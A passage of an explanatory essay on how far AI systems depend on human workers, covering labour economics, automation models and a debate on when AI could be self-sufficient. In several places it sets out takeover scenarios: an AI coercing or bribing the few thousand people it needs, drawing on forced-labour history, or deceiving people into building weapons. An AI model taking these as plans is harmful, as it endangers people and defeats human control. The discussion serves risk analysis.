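Being needed has benefited workers more when they could leave. *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman, 2010) describes a theory of why some rebel groups recruit children and use force. Under this theory, able people have good alternatives and run away if a group coerces them, so threats work only on people with less ability.

Leaving helps only if there is somewhere better to go. Acemoglu and Wolitzky write the outside option as

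ū = ũ − G·γ/(1 − γ),

where ũ is what a worker would earn from an employer who doesn't coerce people, G is the average level of coercion, and γ is the chance that a runaway ends up with another coercive employer. At γ = 0.5 the worker loses G once, and at γ = 0.9 she loses it nine times over. If AI systems with similar aims controlled most of the land and most of the jobs, γ would be close to 1. Several competing AIs might help, as long as they bid against each other for workers and did not agree to return runaways.

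Skill that is hard to monitor has also helped workers get better treatment, as it did for the pick-men at Potosí. But it protects only the workers who have it, so an AI could free its chip engineers while forcing others to haul their materials.

Organization could protect people whose work nobody needs. The historical evidence is mostly about employers, who did badly in England when they were divided and well in Russia when the state took their side. Organized peasants didn't always help each other. Russian villages, for example, objected when members left, because the village was collectively responsible for taxes and everyone else then had to pay more.

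In the budget example, the AI needs only 20 of the 50 people, and if each bargains alone, none of them can demand anything for the other 30. If all 50 refuse to work until the AI supports everyone, it should give in, because it would still have an output of 50 after paying 50 units of upkeep, while a strike would leave it with nothing. They could use the same threat to demand clean air. But the AI could produce 80 with only 20 of them, so it could gain up to 30 units more by getting 20 people to break the strike than by giving in.

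## How replaceable human labor is: evidence from economics

People who disagree about whether AI will keep needing humans disagree first about how easily machines can replace human labor, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If it is low, an optimizer has reason to keep people working even when machines get much cheaper. Economists have estimated it for about half a century, but with data from firms whose machines could do only some of the work.

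### What firms do when wages rise

One common method looks at how firms combine capital (machines, buildings and equipment) with labor when the relative cost changes. If firms minimize their costs, then

log(K/L) = constant + σ·log(w/r),

where K is capital, L is labor, w is the wage and r is the cost of renting a unit of capital. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital, and firms respond by using 3 percent more capital per worker, σ is about 0.3.

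In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 that most economic models assume for convenience. They argue that the true figure is much lower, and that publication bias explains at least half of the difference.

Gechert and colleagues found that noisier estimates of the elasticity tended to be larger, and correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Without selective publication, an estimate's size and noise should be unrelated. But suppose the true elasticity is 0.5 and journals prefer estimates that are at least twice their standard error, a measure of how noisy an estimate is. An estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 would meet that standard, but with a standard error of 0.4, the estimate would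 have to be at least 0.8. The noisier published estimates would therefore be larger.

They reach 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6 on the 95 percent confidence interval, by also giving more weight to better methods. They prefer studies that compare industries instead of whole countries, and studies that use firms' demand for capital as well as labor. They acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective. Other recent estimates are somewhat higher but still below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2021 work on US manufacturing and about 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025).

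Capital and labor have therefore been complements. In a CES production function, any σ below 1 also makes labor essential, but that follows from the formula, not the data. The economies behind these estimates all employed people, so nobody has observed what happens to output as the number of workers approaches zero. The estimates are good evidence about how much a firm changes its workforce after a wage increase, but weak evidence about whether it could ever operate without workers.

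### More time to adjust

A delivery company that has just bought its trucks can do little when drivers' wages rise. In five years it can buy bigger trucks and redesign its routes, and in twenty it may be able to buy trucks that drive themselves. Responses to a price change tend to grow as more things become free to adjust, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle.

The effect can be large even if each technique uses machines and people in fixed proportions, so that its σ is zero. Suppose a firm can choose any technique a, which produces min(a·k, h/a) from k machines and h people. With 100 machines and 100 people, the best choice is a = 1, and output is 100. If the number of people falls to 25, output falls to 25 if the firm can't change its technique, but only to 50 if it can switch to a = 0.5, which needs half as many people per unit of output.

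In general, the firm does best with a = √(h/k), which gives an output of √(kh). This is a Cobb–Douglas function with σ = 1, even though every technique on the list has σ = 0. The list is invented, and one with fewer labor-saving options would give a lower elasticity. People are still essential in this example because every technique uses some human labor, but they would no longer be essential if the list included a technique that used none.

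In Jones and Tonetti's model, as in the replacement model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks themselves are complements. When wages rise, firms hand more tasks to machines, so the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is higher than the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat published estimates of the capital-labor elasticity as an upper limit for tasks, and use 0.3. On this reading, the low estimates are evidence that the economy can't skip tasks, but they don't show whether people have to do them.

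The main reason to doubt that estimates from past machines will carry over to AI is that AI may become able to do every step of a task. *Automation, Partial and Full* analyzes what happens as machines take over the steps of a complex task. While some steps still need people, automating the others increases demand for human work. Once machines can do every step, people and machines switch from complements to substitutes, and people's share of output begins to fall. Data collected before the switch would show strong complementarity even if the switch were a year away.

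### One task without limit

Complementary tasks can hold back output even when machines become extremely good at some of them. Suppose output depends on a machine task, m, and a human task, h, with σ = 0.5. If the human task has weight w, the CES formula becomes

output = 1/(w/h + (1 − w)/m).

Both tasks start at 1, so output is 1. Human work then stays the same while machines do more and more of their own task.

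| Amount of the machine task | Output if the human task has weight 0.5 | Output if the human task has weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 19.6 |
| No limit | 2 | 20 |

Output can at most double in one case and rise twentyfold in the other. For other elasticities below 1, the limit is (1/w)^(σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.3 the limits fall to about 1.3 and 3.6, and at σ = 0.75 they rise to 8 and 8,000. At σ = 1 there is no limit. Whether the estimate is 0.3 or 0.7 therefore matters a great deal, although people are essential either way.

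The human task also becomes more valuable. With a weight of 0.05, a small increase in human work at first adds output at a rate of 0.05 per unit. As the machine task grows without limit, that rate approaches 20, 400 times as much. An optimizer in this position would have a strong reason to keep its workers healthy, but an equally strong reason to build a machine for the human task, because output would then have no ceiling.

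### Weak links in the US economy

Economists call tasks like the human one in this example weak links, because they limit production as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain. Jones and Tonetti find that in American business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. They estimate that productivity would have grown 87 percent less over that period if machines had taken over no new tasks. Improving the existing machines would have helped little, because the tasks left to people would still have limited production.

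These figures depend on how quickly machines took over tasks, which nobody has recorded directly. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the pace, and they call this their "heroic measurement." The estimated share of automated tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If tasks were automated half as fast as estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They label the paper preliminary.

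Their evidence from computers is more direct. The share of business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent recently, while computing power grew enormously. The price of computing fell so far that its share of income shrank despite this growth, as one would expect if computing complements tasks that improved more slowly.

Weak links also limit what AI could add. Jones and Tonetti calculate how much GDP would rise if machines did some work infinitely well and people still did the rest. If machines did all the work that software does now, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent at σ = 0.5. If they did half of all paid human work, a stand-in for everything people do at a computer, it would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3.

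Their simulations of the future drop that restriction. In one, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. In another, machines eventually take over every task. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, the two economies grow at practically the same rate for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the fully automated economy, and owners of capital receive all the income. In the other economy, growth slows and nearly all the income goes to workers. So even decades of ordinary growth would not show whether people were permanently needed. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, full automation leads to infinite income in the model around 2060.

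Complementarity may also promote automation. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model machines that improve as they gather data. If tasks are complements and enough data can make machines arbitrarily productive at any task, machines end up doing almost all tasks. Capital goes disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, because those tasks are the bottlenecks.

The last part takes a long time, because the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. Suppose the share is 10 percent after ten years and falls in inverse proportion to time. It reaches 5 percent after twenty years and 2.5 percent after forty, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before. In a version of the model where the economy also accumulates capital, growth explodes but wages stagnate in the long run.

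Weak links protect the economy from sudden change better than from attack. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging one link can be very costly, so someone could do enormous harm by using an AI that was superhuman only at software to hack the financial system. An AI could therefore be dangerous long before it could do every human job.

### Jobs where every part has to go well

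The tasks within a single job can also be complements. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Neither is much use, because one part done badly spoils the rest. Economists call this an O-ring technology, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

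Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to automation in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, the quality of a product equals the qualities of its tasks multiplied together. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the rest.

Suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the worker's time spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. A worker who splits the time evenly produces ½ × ½ = 0.25. A machine that does one task at quality 0.4 is worse at it than the worker was, but it frees the worker to do the other task at quality 1, so output rises to 0.4. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation like this can also raise the worker's income. They argue that forecasts which simply add up the tasks AI can do will overstate job losses.

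But a small improvement in the machine can suddenly end the job. Suppose the worker costs 0.1, machines are free, and a machine can do either task at quality q. Keeping the worker for one task is worth q − 0.1, and using machines for both is worth q². From q = 0.25 to about 0.89, the firm gives one task to a machine and keeps the worker for the other. Above that, it uses machines for both. The worker's output is at its highest just before the firm makes that switch. If the worker has used that strong position to raise the wage to 0.2, the firm switches at about 0.72.

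How replaceable people are also depends on the order of tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI tends to take over neighboring steps together, and that comparative advantage may then be a poor guide to who does what. For example, suppose an AI can do each of three steps for $2, and a person can do the middle one for $1. If handing the work to the person costs $1 and handing it back costs another $1, the job costs $7 with the person and $6 with the AI alone. People could therefore lose work they are better at because AI does the steps before and after it.

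### When computing can replace any worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens if no weak link is permanent. The model assumes that a finite amount of computing power (compute) is enough to do any kind of human work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. For physical work, "compute" includes the energy that machines use.

Restrepo suggests energy production, science, logistics and national security as likely bottlenecks, which have to expand or become ever more valuable for output to keep growing. All other work is "supplementary," which means the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it. Supplementary work may include hospitality, the arts, customer support and academic economics.

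All bottleneck work eventually goes at least partly to machines. Suppose only people ran the power plants while machines did everything else. The number of workers would stay about the same while the rest of the economy grew, so electricity would become more and more valuable. Eventually it would be worth using some compute to run the plants, however much it took. Comparative advantage can still give people useful work, but it doesn't require AI to leave a whole job to them.

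Wages then depend on the cost of the compute that could do the same work. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of compute to do what an electrician does in an hour, and another unit of compute adds 2 cents to output. An hour of the electrician's work frees 1,000 units for other uses, so it is worth $20. In the long run, a thousandfold increase in compute raises output a thousandfold, but the hour is still worth $20 because another unit of compute still adds 2 cents. People who do supplementary work earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, because otherwise machines would take that work too.

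The share of income that goes to labor therefore falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that computers might eventually perform 10^54. By those estimates, all human brains together would account for less than one part in 10^26 of the world's computing. Today's computers perform about 10^21, as much as 1,000 to 100,000 brains, which suggests the economy is still far from that limit. These comparisons are rough, because an operation in a brain may not be worth the same as one on a chip.

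The path wages take depends on what is scarce. If compute is scarce, total wages rise as machines gradually take over. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a job, the people who do it may earn a large premium until someone works out how.

Edhan and Hellman add that average pay can be misleading even before automation is complete. As human jobs disappear, total labor income can collapse while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. High wages would therefore show that some people were still needed, but not how many. If 1,000 people earn 100 each, and later only 10 people have jobs at 200 each, average pay has doubled but total pay has fallen by 98 percent.

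Restrepo concludes that total wages don't end up lower than before AI, because people could always withdraw from the AI economy and produce what they used to. Restrepo notes that this argument fails if other resources are scarce, since the people who withdrew would have to compete with the AI economy for them. An optimizer that controlled those resources might gain by giving them to machines, even though an hour of the electrician's work is worth $20.

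Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise further objections in *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter. One is that rare minerals and other materials may limit growth regardless of who does the work. Such a limit would slow AI down, but it would give AI no reason to keep people, and could give it more reason to take what they use. They also point out that computers can't replace athletes, because people value sport for the human struggle in it. No machine could supply that labor to customers who care that a human is doing it, but an AI system that wanted more electricity wouldn't be such a customer.

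They show that growth without limit may not require machines to do every task, or to be perfect substitutes for people at any of them. Machines only need to do some set of tasks that lets output grow indefinitely while everything else stays fixed. An AI could then be bad at many human jobs forever and still have little use for the people who do them.

### Physical work that machines can't do

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* accepts most of Restrepo's model but assumes that at least one essential physical task cannot be automated with any amount of compute. It bases this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are often harder for machines than tasks people find difficult, such as advanced mathematics. Labor's share of income then settles at a positive level instead of falling to zero.

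The paper describes this as relaxing an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate. But Restrepo lets costs differ by any finite amount, so the disagreement is about whether any essential task is impossible for machines. A task that is only very hard for machines does not protect labor permanently, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as an hour of mental work, and the supply of compute grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines can do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92, and labor's share of income falls from 100 percent to 50 and then to zero. If compute doubled every year instead, machines could do all the physical work after about 27 years.

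Whether labor's share stays positive also depends on how mental and physical work combine. The paper uses a Cobb–Douglas function, where σ = 1 and each kind of work receives a fixed share of income. With σ below 1, physical workers would eventually receive nearly all income, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulation with permanent weak links. With σ above 1, their share would fall to zero even though machines could never do their work.

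A literally infinite cost is hard to believe. A human body is a physical system that does these tasks on about 100 watts, so it would be surprising if no machine could. But robots may be limited by motors, materials or energy instead of computing, and the example shows how a large enough gap could protect people in physical jobs for most of a century. Labor's share would also stay above zero in Restrepo's model if the supply of compute stopped growing. Thompson and colleagues think its growth may slow because computer chips no longer improve as fast as they used to. According to data they cite, performance per dollar for ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013, though the GPUs used for AI kept improving for longer.

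### Stopping partway

Firms may also leave work to people because the last part of a task costs too much to automate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that AI systems get more accurate with more data and computing, but with diminishing returns. Near-perfect accuracy costs many times as much as good accuracy, which can be cheap.

Suppose a firm can pay people 50 to do a task. An AI system that does 90 percent of it costs 10, and one that does 99 percent costs 100. With the cheaper system, the firm pays 10 for the AI and 5 for people to do the rest, 15 in total. With the better system, it would pay 100.5, so it chooses the cheaper one and keeps some of its workers indefinitely.

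Li and colleagues calculated this trade-off for 420 tasks that involve computer vision, such as visual inspection. They surveyed 3,778 workers and experts to find out how accurate a system must be at each task. They find that if each firm has to develop its own system, only work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks is worth automating, and most of the savings come from systems that do part of a task. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation.

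The result depends on how many users share the development cost. If 100 firms with the same task split it, the cheaper system costs each firm 0.1 for development plus 5 for people, and the better one costs 1 plus 0.5. All the firms now choose the better system, and human work falls to 1 percent of what it was. Li and colleagues also find that far more work becomes worth automating when one system serves the whole economy, and that people then keep only a small part of each automated task. An AI that could copy itself into every workplace would be close to that case.

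### What holds back AI research

How long these protections last depends partly on how fast AI improves, and AI research has its own bottlenecks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI systems could keep speeding up their own progress without more researchers or chips. Better AI makes research more productive, which leads to better AI, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if the productivity gains outweigh the growing difficulty.

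Researchers using an index of AI capabilities made by the research group Epoch AI estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on reports of how much AI has helped engineers, they estimate that the figure has been around 9 percent since AI agents that write code arrived. They stress that this calculation is rough and that the figure has been rising, so AI could cross the threshold soon.

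Human labor is only one of several inputs that could keep the figure down. AI may be able to do some parts of research but not others, for instance because it lacks a good researcher's taste in problems. AI companies would then still need their researchers. The other possible bottlenecks are data and the computing needed to train new models, run them, and test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu (2025) on the possibility that better AI can't make up for a lack of computing to run experiments.

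Shortages of computing and of researchers would protect people in different ways. A computing shortage would delay machines that can do other human jobs, but an AI company short of chips could still dismiss every researcher whose work its systems could do. The company would then depend only on the people who make its chips and supply its power.

Fast progress in AI research wouldn't necessarily spread to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad capabilities that most jobs require. An AI could become very good at improving its own training code and still be unable to repair an electrical transformer.

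## How many people AI systems depend on today, and how fast that could fall

AI systems depend directly on the people who run power plants, chip factories, mines and data centers, and indirectly on the people who feed, house and treat those workers. We can't learn the size of this group from studies of the whole economy. Its size probably matters more for safety than the date when AI needs no one, because an AI that needs only a few thousand people may be able to bribe or threaten them all.

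### What self-sufficiency requires

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after everyone suddenly died, starting with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that people left behind. Cotra works at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do.

Just to stay switched on, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they could make their software more efficient to fit more copies on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centers and power stations. Over longer periods, they would also have to replace materials that ran short, cope with pollution from their own industry, and prepare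 for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI could outlive people without meeting all of these requirements. If it didn't try to grow, it would still need new chips as the old ones wore out, but it would need far fewer mines and factories.

The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might know how to run a power plant, but if the plants still had human crews and few robots, the power would fail soon after the crews died. Cotra expects the necessary automation to be built within a couple of years of AI acquiring the skills, because AI companies are lightly regulated and want to automate their own industry.

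RAND, an American research organization, included a similar requirement in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. To cause human extinction by any of the methods studied, an AI would have to be able to "survive and operate without human maintainers", in The Sociable's wording. It would also need the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, and the ability to win people's help and avoid detection. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They thought engineered diseases or extremely powerful greenhouse gases could cause extinction, but that either would be very hard to carry out.

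Cotra includes this last requirement because an AI that killed everyone too early would die too. RAND includes it because some people would survive the first attack, and to reach them, the AI would have to keep working after society collapsed. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. If the disease killed at random and the AI had depended on 30 million workers, only about 3,000 of them would survive, so the AI would run short of workers long before it had killed everyone.

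The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replies that an AI already in control would have no reason to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or have them build weapons under a false pretext. It would then need to manage without people only at the very end. So RAND's requirement is a much weaker obstacle to killing most people than to killing everyone.

### Ten years or fifty

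Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and has long reported on self-driving cars, expects it to take decades longer. In their debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2026, he puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

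In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that in the early 2030s AI would probably beat the best human experts at any job done on a computer. It could then use human labor to build robots, and perhaps within a year or two the robots could do all the work of making more AI.

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three thresholds along the path. Machines reach what she calls adequacy when they can produce anything at all by themselves, even very badly. Today's farm machines haven't reached it, because farms would produce nothing if nobody could do any farm work. Machines reach parity when losing them would hurt output more than losing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as it already would in chess.

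In the basic model, people stop being essential at adequacy, and by supremacy they no longer contribute enough to justify the resources they use. In between, an optimizer could survive without people but would produce less. That period could be short, since Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy at AI research within a couple of years, parity roughly two years later, and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data, so automating the production of chips and power would then mostly require deploying AI widely and building enough robots.

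She adds that nobody is likely to notice when AI can first do a job adequately, because nobody hands a job over to machines that can barely do it.

### Brains, hands and elbows

Lee doubts that the robots are the easy part. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where the company Starship was delivering lunches with small robots, little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins slowed their spread. He sees a similar pattern in self-driving cars, which could handle 99 percent of situations a decade ago but took years to master the rest.

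Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their software is bad. If she is right, better software could make existing designs useful. Lee attributes more of the problem to their bodies. Robots can dance, which is hard for people, but they struggle to use the right amount of force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so robots have little data for learning touch. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

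Poor hands may not be the main obstacle for robots. Lee says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, even if someone had to redesign machines with bigger knobs. He is more worried about repairs. A human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory.

Robots can be self-sufficient only if repairing them takes less labor than they supply. Suppose a robot works 100 hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes 20 hours of another robot's time. A fifth of all robot labor then goes into repairs. If each repair took 100 hours, the robots would have no time for anything else, and adding more robots wouldn't help, since the new ones would break down just as often.

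The robots also have to replace themselves. Suppose each one lasts for 10,000 hours of work, which leaves 8,000 after repairs. The fleet can grow if making a new robot takes 6,000 hours of robot labor, including its share of the mining, chips and electricity, but a fleet of any size will shrink if it takes 9,000. People do much of that work today, so a company could ship millions of robots without bringing AI much closer to self-sufficiency.

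### Who knows how to run the machines

Lee's second worry is about the tacit knowledge that Heninger described. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there.

Cotra gives two replies. Companies could train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, because automating their work would be profitable. Or AI might get so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second reply is weaker if people are already dead, because the AI would need enough working chips and power to keep running while it made mistakes.

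Lee and Cotra also disagree about how a company would profit from automating chip factories. Lee questions whether a factory would run much faster without its staff. If it wouldn't, automation would save only their salaries. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories, because TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, can't meet AI companies' demand. Lee agrees that more factories would be valuable but thinks the obstacle may be expertise that is hard to move abroad. In that case, a company could profit by automating the expertise while leaving the physical work to people.

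Collier raised a harder problem for Cotra, which is that the supply chain includes thousands of minor parts and materials, and few companies have much reason to train an AI on each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of this work together, much as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time. This is possible, but her forecast then depends heavily on general-purpose robots working well within ten years.

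AI might also bypass robots. Cotra imagines very intelligent systems directing laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These would need no mines or motor factories, so most of Lee's objections wouldn't apply. Lee grants that a smart enough AI would probably find something, but compares the task to building a real bird. Airplanes outdo birds in some ways, yet engineers are nowhere near making a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks the technology could take decades to develop. There is little evidence either way, and Cotra says it is hard to be confident that the chance of this route is very low.

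### The robots of 2026

Even counting humanoid robots is difficult. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives one research firm's figure of 19,100 shipped worldwide, and Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000. Another firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. But the head of a Chinese industry body claimed that China alone shipped more than 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

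Some of the difference may come from what each of them counts as a humanoid. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree, one of the two largest makers, objects that the other, AgiBot, includes robots on wheels in its total. All the research firms' counts show fast growth. The lowest is more than triple the 5,100 that the same firm counted a year earlier, and Counterpoint's total for the first nine months of 2026 passed 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

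Few of these robots do the kind of work AI depends on. According to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario Web, about a third of the first-half shipments went into entertainment, 27 percent into research and collecting data, and 19 percent into guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 12.8 percent, or roughly 2,800 robots, and logistics 4.9 percent. But WAM, citing another source, reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent. "Commercial" may include shows and guided tours, which would explain much of the gap.

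The robots can do more than they could a few years ago. At a trade fair in Shanghai, according to City News Service, an AgiBot robot inserted optical modules, which link the computers in AI data centers, with millimeter precision. Another company's robot plugged memory cards and fans into running servers, and a factory in the city already uses that company's system to install the cards. AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink says it has made more than 15,000 robot hands and that its newest one senses touch over its whole surface (City News Service, *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*). This is some evidence that hands won't hold robots back for decades, but a demonstration at a fair doesn't show how often a robot would make mistakes over a year of regular work.

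The news about repairs is less encouraging. Fortune (2026) quotes an assessment that humanoids are still expensive to make, fragile, and dependent on highly structured surroundings. AgiBot told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that building a working prototype and maintaining robots over the long term are separate challenges.

Large manufacturers still mostly buy robots that aren't humanoid. Toyota estimates that it may need about 400,000 robots from 2028 on, but most would be conventional industrial machines, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). By comparison, companies worldwide bought about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional work in 2025. Lee expects this pattern to continue, because for most tasks a simpler robot can do 90 percent of the job more cheaply and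 a person can do the rest.

Counterpoint expects makers to ship about 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026. IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 for 2030, which would mean growth of about 79 percent a year. At that rate, the total ever shipped would pass 100 million in 2038. If shipments doubled every year, the total would pass that mark in 2036, when Cotra's ten years end.

Wear would make little difference to this date, because when production doubles every year, about half of all the robots ever made are less than a year old. Even if every robot wore out after one year, 100 million would be at work by the end of 2037. A bigger problem is that customers might stop buying such short-lived robots, which would end the doubling.

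Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. That is close to the extrapolation, so he and Cotra agree fairly well about the speed of scaling up. They disagree about whether scaling up has started, because Lee doesn't think anyone has built the prototype yet.

### From tens of millions to thousands

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She would like someone to work through the whole supply chain and record what people and machines each do at every step.

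Anyone counting the people AI systems depend on would have to decide whether to include those who support the workers in the AI supply chain. Suppose every 100 of these workers need 50 other people to provide their food, housing and medicine, those 50 need 25 more, and so on. The total is then 200, so replacing one power-plant worker with a machine would also remove the need for one other person elsewhere.

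Cotra thinks the threat depends heavily on whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand. At $100,000 a year each, 30 million workers would cost $3 trillion a year, while a thousand would cost $100 million, which an AI could perhaps earn or steal. A thousand people could also live in one guarded place. The long history of forced labor suggests that an AI using threats instead of money would have plenty of methods to copy.

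An AI might not need threats to get the workers it depends on. If one person in 10,000 were willing to help an AI take over, there would be about 800,000 willing people worldwide. They couldn't run a system that needed 30 million workers, but they could easily staff one that needed a few thousand, if enough of them had the right skills or could learn them.

A small group would also have some advantages, because a thousand people can organize a strike more easily than 30 million, and governments could protect or withdraw them more easily. But AI might not need them for long. Lee points out that if AI lacked only a thousand human bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. This could be affordable even if the robots were far too expensive to replace 30 million workers.

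Partly for this reason, Lee doubts that the number will fall to thousands before robots can do nearly everything. Much of the work that is hard to automate is spread around the world. People have to climb telephone poles, move through crawl spaces to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when its machines get stuck. Even if a robot could do 99 percent of each job, a person would still have to be there for the rest.

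### Automating most of a growing system

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire people for the rest, and then expand the whole system. The expansion can partly offset the automation. Suppose AI systems depend on 30 million people now. If machines take over 99 percent of the work, 300,000 people are still needed. If the system then grows tenfold, it needs 3 million.

| Share of the work automated | People employed at today's size | At 10 times the size | At 100 times the size |
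|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 million | 15 million | 150 million |
| 99% | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |

If 99 percent of the work were automated, a hundredfold expansion would bring employment back to 30 million. You couldn't tell from the number of jobs alone that AI had become less dependent on people.

The number of people AI employs can be much larger than the number it needs to survive. Suppose a system that needed 300,000 workers grew a hundredfold and came to employ 30 million. If it then lost 99 percent of them, it could shut down 99 percent of its data centers and continue at its original size with the remaining 300,000. It would need the other workers only to stay at its larger size. An AI that cared a lot about its output would still have a strong reason not to lose them, but one that expected to build replacements within a few years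 might accept the loss, much as a company closes a factory for a few months to refit it.

The calculation assumes that the system shrinks smoothly, but Lee's example of the mine suggests that it might not. A chip factory a hundredth of the size may still need every one of its materials, so someone might have to stay at each mine even if it was nearly idle. This would raise the minimum number of people needed, perhaps by a lot. Finding out how much would require a map like the one Cotra wants.

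### Workers with earpieces

AI may replace most of workers' knowledge before robots can do their physical tasks. In the debate, Cotra describes unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI can see what they see and tell them what to do. Lee agrees that a society could in principle run this way, with AI making all the major decisions, and that this might become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, not a thousand, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

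In this scenario, AI could still need as many people, but their position would be much worse because nearly any healthy adult could do the work and a worker who refused would be easy to replace. Heninger's argument that an AI would have to control specific skilled people all over the world would then be much weaker, though the AI would still need somebody in each place.

An earpiece is only as useful as the AI's instructions. If Lee is right that much of the know-how exists only in engineers' heads, an AI would have to acquire it before it could pass it on. Even then, some skills would be hard to put into words. Someone who has never soldered can follow every instruction and still ruin the circuit board. So earpieces would probably be used for carrying, cleaning and swapping standard parts sooner than for delicate repairs.

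### What to watch

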